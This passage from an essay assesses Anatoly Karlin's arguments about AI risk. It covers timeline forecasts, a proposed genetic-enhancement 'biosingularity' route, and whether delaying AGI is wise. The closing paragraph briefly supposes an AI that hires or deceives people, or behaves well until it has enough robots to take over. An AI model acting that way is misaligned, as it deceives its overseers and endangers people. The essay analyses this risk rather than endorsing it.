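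Later forecasts have moved towards that example. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast became earlier by a similar amount. Their reasons included results from newly evaluated models and an updated version of the research group METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. If Kokotajlo is right, the period in which a conventional war could delay AI by five years is nearly over.

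### The biosingularity

Karlin hoped that people might use a delay to pursue a "safer" Biosingularity, a runaway advance in science driven by genetically enhanced people, who would then have time to solve alignment. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2009), a post on another blog, had already used the term for rapid progress in biology generally, although Khan presented it as Karlin's own.

Thousands of gene variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos, but in 2019 a team led by Shai Carmi estimated that picking the best of ten by predicted IQ would gain only about 2.5 points on average. Much larger gains would require many rounds of selection in the laboratory. Scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, create embryos, and repeat the process with cells from the most promising embryos, without waiting for children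 to grow up. Biologists have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs but have not done the same with humans. Producing enhanced people in large numbers would probably also require artificial wombs, and no one has yet built one that can sustain a whole pregnancy.

If all this were ready for wide use in 15 to 30 years, which is optimistic for such heavily regulated medicine, the first children would need about another twenty years before they could contribute much to science. Counting from 2025, that would be between 2060 and 2075, more than thirty years after Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder.

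A five-year delay, one of Karlin's estimates, would be too short for even one generation of enhanced children. The delay of several decades that he thought might follow a nuclear war could be long enough, but the war would also wreck laboratories, and he expected such catastrophes to bring "dark and conspiratorial politics" intolerant of transhumanism. A negotiated pause on AI would suit his plan much better than a disaster, provided that governments could maintain it for half a century.

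Enhanced people would also pose an alignment problem. Intelligence does not make people kind, and clever humans already deceive, conspire and seize power. Engineers can copy an AI, return it to an earlier version, test it in thousands of artificial situations and read at least some of its reasoning. They can do none of this with a person, and each experiment in breeding for good character would take twenty years. Karlin's side can answer that enhanced people would grow up in families, with human feelings and among other humans, and that societies have long experience of restraining gifted individuals. This is a real advantage while the enhanced are few and only somewhat cleverer than everyone else, but it is much less reassuring for a large population far more intelligent than any human who has lived.

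### Whether to hurry

Karlin took the main premises of the AI doom argument as his starting point and wrote that, if the reasoning about observers fails, humanity could "just build AGI and banally die soon afterwards". He mentioned that AGI might instead be "inherently self-aligning", but gave no reason to expect it. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without sharing their aims.

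He gave more attention to the possibility that waiting is the greater danger. A soldier crossing a minefield should go slowly and mark the path, but one under artillery fire should run. He wrote that most people on LessWrong see AI as a minefield. He contrasted them with Robin Hanson, Michael Woodley and Roko Mijic, who argue that falling fertility and genetic decline leave only a limited time to reach a posthuman future before civilization weakens. Mijic is presumably the "Roko" whom Reletter lists as a writer for Karlin's newsletter. Karlin called the Age of Malthusian Industrialism his own "related model" and added that the harsher society that followed it would put less effort into alignment.

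The genetic part of this argument is weak for a wait of only twenty years. At 0.3 points a decade, the average would fall by 0.6 points and there would be about 9 per cent fewer people above 130, other things being equal. That is a small loss if the extra research would make AI substantially safer. Falling fertility is a better reason for concern, because it will reduce the number of young researchers in many rich countries, though world population should keep growing for decades.

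Karlin's other reason for not waiting, which does not depend on genetics, is that the world will be much less automated in 2030 than in 2050, even if AI makes no further progress. An AI that wanted to do without people would find it harder in 2030, when humans will still do most of the physical work of running power stations and chip factories. This is a sensible point about how quickly such an AI could take over, but the protection is only temporary. An AI that needed human labour could hire people, deceive them or behave well until it had enough robots.
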